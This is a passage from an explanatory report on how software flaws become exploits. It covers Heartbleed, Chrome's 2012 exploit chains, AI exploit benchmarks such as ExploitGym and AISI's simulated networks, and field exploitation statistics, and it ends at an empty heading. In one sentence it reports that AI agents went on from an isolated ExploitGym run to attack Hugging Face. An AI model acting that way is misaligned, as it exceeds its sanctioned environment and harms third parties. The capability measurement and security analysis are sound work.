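Two people succeeded within about nine hours. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, sent at least 2.5 million requests, and that Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre needed about 100,000. Sullivan noted that Cloudflare had rebooted the server that day, which might have helped both people. In a later post, Cloudflare gave an explanation that didn't depend on a reboot, and listed fourteen winners.

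The explanation depends on how the key was made. In RSA, the encryption system that the server used, the owner picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product:

*n* = *p* × *q*

Everybody can see *n*, but it is too large for anyone to work out its two prime factors, *p* and *q*. Anyone who learns either one can calculate the private key. OpenSSL kept both primes in memory because they made its calculations faster. Most of the winners searched the leaked memory for a number that divided *n* exactly, which confirmed that it was one of the primes.

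Cloudflare had been right that the original key stayed out of reach at its low address. But OpenSSL made temporary copies of the primes as it calculated, and some ended up among the incoming messages. Rubin Xu, a Cambridge doctoral student and one of the winners, traced the cause in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*. OpenSSL normally erased its temporary numbers, but when one outgrew its space, OpenSSL moved it to a larger space and released the old one without erasing it. This happened every time a visitor set up an encrypted connection, so the remains of *p* could turn up in many places.

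Xu needed only part of *p*, because a known mathematical method can reconstruct a prime from a fragment of it. He found 242 usable fragments in 10,000 replies, or about one in every 41. That rate is consistent with Cloudflare's report that he got the key from his first 50 replies. Another researcher pointed out that Xu's explanation accounted for the fragments but not for the complete primes other people had found, which came from a separate, long-lived copy.

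Cloudflare's own test had failed because its test server had hardly any visitors. More encrypted traffic meant more leftover copies, and the challenge server received a lot of traffic, including over 75 million Heartbleed attacks in five days. The company now estimated that a dedicated attacker could get a key from a vulnerable server within two hours. Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited* reports that the company revoked and reissued over 100,000 certificates.

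Many other operators did much less. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10 percent of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the announcement replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14 percent kept the same private key, so the replacement gave them no protection.

It remains unknown whether anyone used Heartbleed before the announcement. Server logs wouldn't show it, but recordings of network traffic would, because the reply to an attack is larger than the request. Durumeric and colleagues searched recordings from three research institutions and a honeypot, some going back to early 2012, and found no attempt before 7 April 2014. This is good evidence against widespread scanning during the periods recorded, but weak evidence against a careful attacker with a few chosen targets.

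The first attempt in the recordings came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April there were 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, though about two-thirds came from two public services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable. Seven attackers succeeded 103 times, against twelve machines.

### Chrome in 2012 and the need for several flaws

The Heartbleed attack needed only one flaw because no barrier separated the faulty code from the secrets in the server's memory. Chrome, Google's web browser, has several layers of protection. It handles web pages in *renderers*, separate processes confined to a sandbox, while a more trusted browser process deals with the user's files and settings. An attacker who takes over a renderer still can't install a program or read the user's documents.

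In March 2012 Google held Pwnium, a contest that paid researchers to break through these layers. One of the two winning entries, by a researcher known as Pinkie Pie, used six bugs. The table follows Google's account in the Chromium Blog's *Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012).

| Bug | Role in the chain | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Page preloading | Started a type of plug-in that ordinary web pages may not run | The plug-in's sandbox was even stricter than the renderer's |
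| Arithmetic in graphics code | Gave control of the graphics process, which the plug-in could send commands to | The graphics process had a sandbox too, though a looser one |
| Internal connections | Let the graphics process impersonate a new renderer | Ordinary renderers have few privileges |
| Page navigation | Opened the extension manager, a privileged page that the attacker could then impersonate | Only the browser process should decide where an extension is loaded from |
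| Extension loading | Let the extension manager choose that location | Chrome should ask the user before installing |
| Missing confirmation | Installed the attacker's extension without asking | Nothing, because the extension ran outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges |

Several of these bugs would have looked minor in isolation, so rating the severity of each one separately would have missed what they could do together. The preloading bug moved the attacker into a more restrictive sandbox, but that sandbox could communicate directly with the graphics process. The missing confirmation mattered only if an attacker could start an installation.

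*A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (Chromium Blog, 2012) describes Sergey Glazunov's entry, which involved no memory corruption. He combined two bugs so that he could run his own script inside other sites' pages. Google rated this flaw "High", but the prize required a "Critical" result, meaning a lasting attack on the user's account. Glazunov therefore targeted Chrome's internal pages, some of which have special privileges.

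Four barriers stood in his way. The internal page he could reach had no sensitive functions, and Chrome kept it separate from other internal pages. Chrome also granted privileges only to processes that had opened an internal page in the normal way. Most of the sensitive pages also had a policy that blocked the original flaw.

Glazunov got past these barriers by exploiting a series of smaller mistakes. For example, the page he reached first was an error page, one of the few internal pages without the protective policy. The last was a quirk in the design of Windows that caused a trusted program to load the attacker's code. Google counted 14 "bugs, quirks and missed hardening opportunities", though it admitted in a footnote that it was easy to lose count. Some of the 14 may not have been vulnerabilities by the usual definitions, because a missing layer of protection breaks no security rule and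 nobody could have attacked Chrome with the Windows quirk alone.

Google's two accounts list the same navigation bug, 117417, in both chains, where it helped the attacker reach a privileged page. A small flaw at a boundary that many attacks have to cross can be more useful to attackers than its own effect suggests, and fixing it can break more than one chain. Google blocked both exploits within 24 hours of seeing them. It then fixed the individual bugs and made the internal pages harder to abuse, since an attacker may be able to replace a fixed bug with another.

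In October 2012 Pinkie Pie won again with only two bugs, according to Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012). One gave him control of the renderer. The other, in the code that Chrome's processes use to communicate, let him escape the sandbox. Two were enough because each broke through a whole layer, whereas most of the flaws in the March chains got the attacker only part of the way through one.

Longer chains are also less reliable. If each of six links worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about 53 percent of the time. Pinkie Pie's first chain included a race, in which the graphics process had to connect before the real renderer did.

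### Misjudged faults and unpublished failures

Other experts had underestimated flaws before Errata Security and Cloudflare did. Dullien lists three other cases where, by his account, much of the security and computer science community wrongly thought that attackers couldn't make meaningful use of a memory error.

One fault was in Sendmail, then the most popular program for passing email between servers. CERT Coordination Center's *Remote Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003) warned that the flaw might give a remote attacker the program's privileges, which usually meant full control of the machine. Last Stage of Delirium, a Polish research group, published a working demonstration almost immediately. The Register's *LSD puts Sendmail bug under the microscope* (2003) pointed out that the faulty function was supposed to be a security measure.

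This case fits Dullien's description only loosely. *Public Exploit Available for Sendmail Flaw* (Webster, 2003) reports that the Polish group tentatively judged the flaw less serious than people had feared. The group called exploitation "quite difficult" and said its method affected only machines running Slackware, a version of Linux. But it couldn't rule out another way to exploit the flaw. Eric Allman (2003), who wrote Sendmail, repeated that warning on the Bugtraq mailing list. He told users whose systems didn't crash under the demonstration to install the patch anyway, since an attacker might be able to alter other important values in memory.

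The Apache web server had a flaw that caused it to copy a block of memory with a negative length. Computers can interpret a negative number as an enormous positive one, so one would expect the copy to run into forbidden memory and crash the program. But in June 2002 a group called GOBBLES Security published an exploit for the flaw, titled "Ending a few arguments with one simple attachment".

Dullien's most surprising case involves random bit flips in hardware. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker has only limited control over which bits change, so Rowhammer looked more like a reliability problem than a way to attack a system. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien used it to gain the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Dullien therefore knows this case first-hand but also has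 a stake in it, and he doesn't say how many experts had been wrong.

All three cases are wrong dismissals, partly because these are easier to discover than false alarms. A working exploit exposes a wrong dismissal, but when experts wrongly call a flaw dangerous, vendors patch it before anyone learns that it couldn't be exploited. Dullien's list shows that confident dismissals can be wrong, but not how often they are.

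A reconstructed case, such as Heartbleed or the Chrome chains, shows that a route from fault to attack existed in particular versions of a program at a particular time. It doesn't show how typical the route was. Google paid for complete exploits, so its accounts describe two researchers who finished. The accounts don't mention how many bugs the researchers tried and abandoned or how many other people gave up. Cloudflare, unusually, published a failed attempt, but outsiders showed within hours that more was possible than its failure suggested. To learn how often attempts fail, researchers have to record all of them from the start.

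## Experiments on building exploits, by people and by AI

Researchers can set an automated system the same task hundreds of times and count the failures. Most such tests since 2025 involve AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again. There is much less evidence about people. Tests that compare a model with a person often rely on an expert's estimate of how long the work would take the person.

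People tend to describe all of these tests as "hacking", but they measure four different tasks:

- *Finding* a fault means picking it out of a program's code or behaviour.
- *Triggering* it means producing an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing.
- *Exploiting* it means using that misbehaviour to break a security rule.
- *Attacking a network* means linking exploits, stolen passwords and other steps until the attacker controls a target deep inside an organisation.

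The amount of work between triggering a fault and exploiting it varies. Triggering Heartbleed was enough to read a server's memory, whereas Pinkie Pie needed six bugs to take control of a user's computer from a web page.

### Before language models

In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that an attacker's software can get much of the information it needs for an exploit from a patch. Patches often add a missing check, so an input that fails the new check may break the old program. Their system compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs and generated such inputs automatically.

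DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. In this contest, fully automatic systems wrote exploits against their opponents' programs and patched their own. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that these were special programs on a special operating system, so the contest didn't show that the same systems could attack ordinary software. Many other early exploit generators were also limited. They handled only one type of flaw, or worked only with certain defences switched off.

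### Finding and triggering flaws

DARPA returned to the idea with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025. Systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Some reports give a discovery rate of 77 percent instead of 86 because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

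To prove a flaw in the contest, a system had to submit an input that made the program behave abnormally, but it didn't have to exploit the flaw. Most of the planted flaws were new variations on old ones, which made it harder for a language model to succeed by reproducing an answer from its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes, could find the same flaws. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, where members of the winning team also worked. Under laboratory conditions the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, so over half could be found without AI. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, many of which required an input that had a complicated format or met some logical condition. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. But they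 attribute much of the winner's lead to reliability, because some of its closest rivals stopped working partway through.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is much lower than the cost per flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, it counts every successful submission, such as a triggering input or a patch, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the cost of patching.

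Two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, also require an agent to trigger a flaw but not to build a working exploit. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that reproduces the flaw. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which has 920 flaws from 139 projects, the agent has to find the flaw, trigger it, and then patch it. *CyberGym-E2E* calls the triggering step "exploiting" the flaw, although the agent doesn't have to gain anything an attacker would want. Both benchmarks use flaws that were already public, so a flaw or its patch may have been in a model's training data.

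### From a known flaw to an exploit

*CVE-Bench* (2025) measures exploitation in web applications. It contains 40 known flaws, each with a CVSS base score of at least 9.0 and a working exploit, which shows that every task is possible. Because the score partly reflects ease of attack, the sample probably over-represents flaws that are easier to exploit.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results, lists scores of 7 to 12.5 percent for the original tests in March 2025 and 90 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI reported the newer score, using version 1.0 of the benchmark, and later reviewers found problems with that version's scoring. In version 2.1, an agent also has to run code on the server to succeed, whereas uploading a file was enough before. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the 90 percent may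 be inflated.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from triggering to exploiting on a much larger scale. Each of its 898 tasks starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. 520 of the flaws are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 are in the Linux kernel. An AI agent has two hours to make the target run code without permission. It proves this by submitting a "flag", a secret value that it couldn't otherwise read. A second AI agent then checks whether the first agent exploited the intended flaw.

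Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of code and data in memory, for the main test. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Intended flaw exploited | Intended flaw exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 65 | 54 | 3 |
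| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 11 | 4 | 0 |

With the defences off and the triggering input provided, the best model exploited the intended flaw in only 17 percent of the tasks. With the defences on, it repeated fewer than a third of those successes. The defences probably explain most of this drop, but they may not explain all of it, because each result comes from a single attempt and some of the successes might have failed on a second try even with the defences off.

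The agents often captured a flag by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. In a few cases it decided that the intended flaw was hopeless and looked for another. The test was designed to measure exploitation, but it therefore also gave evidence that the agents can find flaws.

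A failure in ExploitGym is harder to interpret than one in *CVE-Bench*, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. At least one agent succeeded on 239 of them, counting longer runs of up to six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour of these runs, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they judged the flaw unexploitable, as human experts had done with a flaw in the Apache web server. Some of the models' judgements may have been correct.

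The conditions were also easier than an attacker's, because an agent could reset the target after a failed attempt and no owner was there to notice the crashes. The targets were isolated copies, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went on from an ExploitGym run to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Academics designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview was tested in collaboration with Anthropic and received some extra instructions. Claude Code alone judged its results, while most other models' results had a second judge. In a comparison with human reviewers on 58 attempts, Claude Code wrongly accepted two. Errors at that rate wouldn't erase Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but the difference in instructions makes the comparison between the models less exact.

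*ExploitBench* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, records how far an agent gets with each of 41 recent flaws in V8. The stages run from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, through reading and writing memory, to running any code the attacker wants. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test with its British counterpart. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, scored 32 percent overall but never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A score that gives credit for the early stages can therefore make a model look much closer to a finished exploit than it is.

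### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) is Anthropic's account of its new model. In one experiment, the company gave its models about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-level scale. At the highest level, the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest levels, one on the third and none on the highest. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest levels and reached the highest in ten programs. Those ten were fewer than 2 percent of the crashes it caused.

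In the most widely quoted result, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. According to a footnote, the target had no browser sandbox or other outer defences, so an attacker who broke into a real copy of Firefox this way would probably still need to escape the sandbox. Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits it describes worked on fully hardened systems, which can't be true of the Firefox exploits.

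The company also reported several exploits that nobody had written before. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, and exploited it without human help to gain full control of the machine over the network. Two standard defences that should have made this difficult did not apply to the faulty code. In other cases, the model chained two to four flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

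Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit the kernel from another machine. It also couldn't build a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that separates virtual machines in the cloud.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and built exploits for more than half of them. For a few flaws, it referred to exploits that other people had already published, so memory may have helped. Carlini and colleagues don't think memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

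The cost depends on whether one counts the failures. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Building one of the more complicated Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

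Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims when Anthropic made them, because fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had patches and the company withheld the details of the rest. Instead it published hashes, short codes calculated from its reports, which let it show later that the reports had existed in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash reveals nothing about what a report contains. Anthropic also hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. This supports the severity ratings, but is weaker evidence of how many of the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit.

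The comparisons with people are mostly anecdotes. Expert testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits would have taken them weeks to build. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, but Anthropic didn't report how often such attempts failed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus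 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at this task than the earlier one. If the two were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the later version would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. A second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, provides better evidence. The later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did.

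AISI has somewhat better human comparisons for shorter tasks that each test one skill. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used estimates for the others. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task that models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. But the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so the tasks were too easy to measure the models' limits.

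By July other models could finish The Last Ones too. CAISI reports that the two best had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 in one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Attempts are also fairly cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one, whether or not it succeeds, at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already old.

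The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended network because its builders built in a route to the target. It also has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, has stronger protection, and AISI did not plant a route through it. The network took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's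 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. They still had to work out the rest of the attack themselves.

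AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a larger budget or help from a person might improve the results. It doesn't apply to the models' chances against a real company, where somebody may be watching for attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warns that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

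### How far laboratory and outside results agree

Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 in both Anthropic's own tests and outside ones, but the size of the gap varied. It had about 90 times as many successes in Anthropic's Firefox test and about ten times as many in ExploitGym, and it completed a little over a third more steps in The Last Ones. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Opus 4.6 was already good at many of the steps in a network attack, but it had hardly ever produced a complete browser exploit, so even a moderate number of successes by Mythos Preview would have looked like an enormous improvement.

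OpenAI (2026) says GPT-6 Astra reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale and can find previously unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, supports the claim about unknown flaws. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited new flaws in a widely used database and in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, though again without the browser's sandbox.

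Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category, and none of Astra's successes were against fully hardened targets. Astra was far better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but only slightly better at evading detection, scoring 52 percent on those tasks compared with Sol's 51 percent.

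## How often and how fast faults are exploited in the field

Researchers measure how often flaws are exploited by counting attacks on real systems, because laboratory tests show only what attackers could do. Most published flaws never appear in these counts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the group saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431.

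Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, so other exploited flaws must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. This fits the group's view that most of the growth came from n-days. But the monthly numbers are small, and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes the group's warning that one vendor's release schedule or one burst of attacks can change a month's total.

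VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities and gets a rate six times as high as Google's. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws first known to be attacked in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in that time. Many of the 495 were years old, whereas Google's rate covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck also draws on many sources, 79 of which were the first to report an attack on some flaw in those six months. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the software used to run websites.

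VulnCheck's rate peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023. It has fallen since because the number of published flaws (CVEs) has grown much faster than the number of exploited ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose 45 percent.

The number of vulnerabilities counted as exploited therefore depends on which list is used. In March 2026, *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) compared four such lists. CISA's had 1,536 entries, the European Union's 1,547, VulnCheck's 4,621 and VulnDB's 6,810. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database, and so has a reason to favour the longest list.

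Published exploit code is a poor indicator of which flaws are attacked. VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which didn't work. But in 2025 the company found the first evidence of attacks on only 884 flaws, some of them older. Attackers can also exploit flaws that have no public code. About a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

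Attackers often get in without an exploit. In 44 percent of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 investigated in 2025, they used a valid account that lacked a second login check. They got in through a vulnerability in 25 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

### What happened to the flaws that AI found

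VulnCheck combined a list from Berkeley researchers with its own list of flaws credited to Anthropic to get 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent). The company concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers. Garrity (2026) adds in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the rate is lower than past rates for flaws in general.

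This conclusion is uncertain. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The comparison is also uneven, because the 1.4 percent for all flaws includes attacks on very old ones, while most AI-found flaws have probably not been public for long. Another possible comparison is with all flaws published in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 such flaws, and attackers used roughly 200 of them, or 0.6 percent, within 31 days of publication. AI-found flaws then appear about twice as likely to be exploited as the average, although some AI-found flaws have been public for longer than 31 days.

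Google's figures give a possible reason. Half of the flaws that its researchers identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. They rated 39 percent of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69 percent of the rest. They think these differences arose mostly because people often pointed the AI systems at infrastructure and at boundaries between privilege levels. For example, an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that lets an attacker run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

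Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning about AI-assisted discovery, has so far had little visible effect on attacks. VulnCheck reports that of the 23,019 findings Anthropic claimed, 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had used one. VulnCheck calls the capability "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But attackers can't study a patch or an announcement that doesn't exist yet, so the unpublished findings are almost no evidence of what attackers would do with them. These figures also don't measure how many flaws attackers are finding with their own AI.

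### Why estimates of speed range from hours to months

The shortest estimates come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the site's average time to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The site projects that the average will fall to an hour in 2027 and eventually to a minute. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, and Rapid7's estimate is five days, down from 8.5.

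| Source | Event that ends the measurement | Flaws included | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Earliest exploit or attack in its data | Those that already have one | Mean of just over a day |
| Rapid7 | CISA adds the flaw to its list | Those on CISA's list | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |
| VulnCheck | Earliest evidence of an attack | Those first known to be exploited in the period, however old | Median of 80 days |

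Rapid7's mean is nearly six times its median because a few slow cases pull up the mean. Rapid7 also measures the delay to the date CISA publishes, which is when CISA listed the flaw rather than when attackers first used it. The measured delay would therefore shrink if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers acted no sooner.

The Zero Day Clock has more serious problems. Jericho noticed that the site defined its measurement in two ways, as the time from a CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation and as the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. In February 2026 the site counted public proofs of concept as exploits, but by March its disclaimer excluded them from the calculation.

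The site uses a CVE record's publication date as the disclosure date, but the record can appear long after the flaw becomes public. Jericho's extreme example is a Sendmail flaw disclosed in 1983, before CVE existed. Even a short lag can make an n-day look like a zero-day. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and the CVE record appears on 20 March. The attack came nine days after disclosure, but the site would record it as ten days before. Jericho thinks such errors help explain why the site counted 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB had 89.

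When the site calculates a median, it sets negative delays to zero. Once more than half the flaws in a year count as zero-days, the median is zero, no matter how long attackers took to exploit the others. By May 2026, the site classified 73.2 percent of the flaws as zero-days.

The figures for the early years are unreliable in the opposite direction, because they can overstate the delay. Resilient Cyber reports a median of 771 days for 2018, but Jericho points out that hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploitation then. If attackers used a flaw within a week in 2018 but the first surviving record of its exploitation dates from 2021, the delay looks like three years. Jericho suspects that the steep fall in the site's chart reflects its data more than attackers' behaviour, but concedes that this is hard to prove without the raw data.

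### How incomplete follow-up makes attackers look faster

A recent year would look fast even if the dates were perfect. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days after publication. The average delay is

(1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) / 4 ≈ 278 days.

An analyst who has only 180 days of data can't see the last attack, because it hasn't happened yet, and gets

(1 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 37 days.

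The median also falls, from 55 days to 10, although the attackers behaved identically. If the analyst compares these flaws with a set from several years earlier, attackers will seem to have become much faster. The average for the recent flaws will rise as the slower exploits appear.

The Zero Day Clock's chart for 2026 seems to overstate how quickly attackers exploit flaws. In May, it showed that attackers had used every 2026 flaw in the data within six weeks of disclosure, while about 24 percent of the 2025 flaws had gone unused for longer. But a flaw enters the data only when it has an exploit, so one disclosed in March and first exploited in December can't appear until December. The great majority of vulnerabilities never enter the data, yet Tom's Hardware took the chart to mean that very few now stay unexploited for more than a couple of weeks.

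A short follow-up period also makes exploitation look rarer than it is. Google's count of 141 exploited flaws will probably rise as attackers exploit more of those disclosed in 2026, so the rate of 0.23 percent is provisional.

VulnCheck avoids part of the problem by starting with all the flaws whose first known attack fell in a given period, then checking when each was published.

| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
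|---|---|---|
| None (attacked by the day of publication) | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days hardly changed, from 38.0 percent in 2025 to 38.6 percent in 2026. The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, but this isn't a steady trend. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put that share at 23.6 percent for 2024, lower than in 2025.

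These figures also show how much incomplete follow-up can exaggerate the share of zero-days. Attackers had used 116 of the 2026 cases by publication day, or 23 percent. Without the cases that took longer than 31 days, only 191 remain, and the same 116 make up 61 percent, which is much closer to the Zero Day Clock's 73 percent.

Measuring delays backwards from attacks also introduces a bias, because the typical delay shrinks when the number of new flaws grows, even if attackers are no quicker with any particular flaw. Suppose attackers start using one in a hundred of this year's flaws and one in a hundred of last year's. If both years produced the same number of flaws, half of the newly exploited ones are from this year. If this year's number doubles, two-thirds are. The number of CVEs grew by 45 percent in six months, so this effect could explain some of the fall in VulnCheck's median.

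A better test follows the flaws published in each period for the same length of time. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to its comparison figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. This is the best evidence against a general acceleration up to June 2026, but it doesn't rule out faster attacks on particular kinds of product or later in the year.

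### Flaws that stay secret

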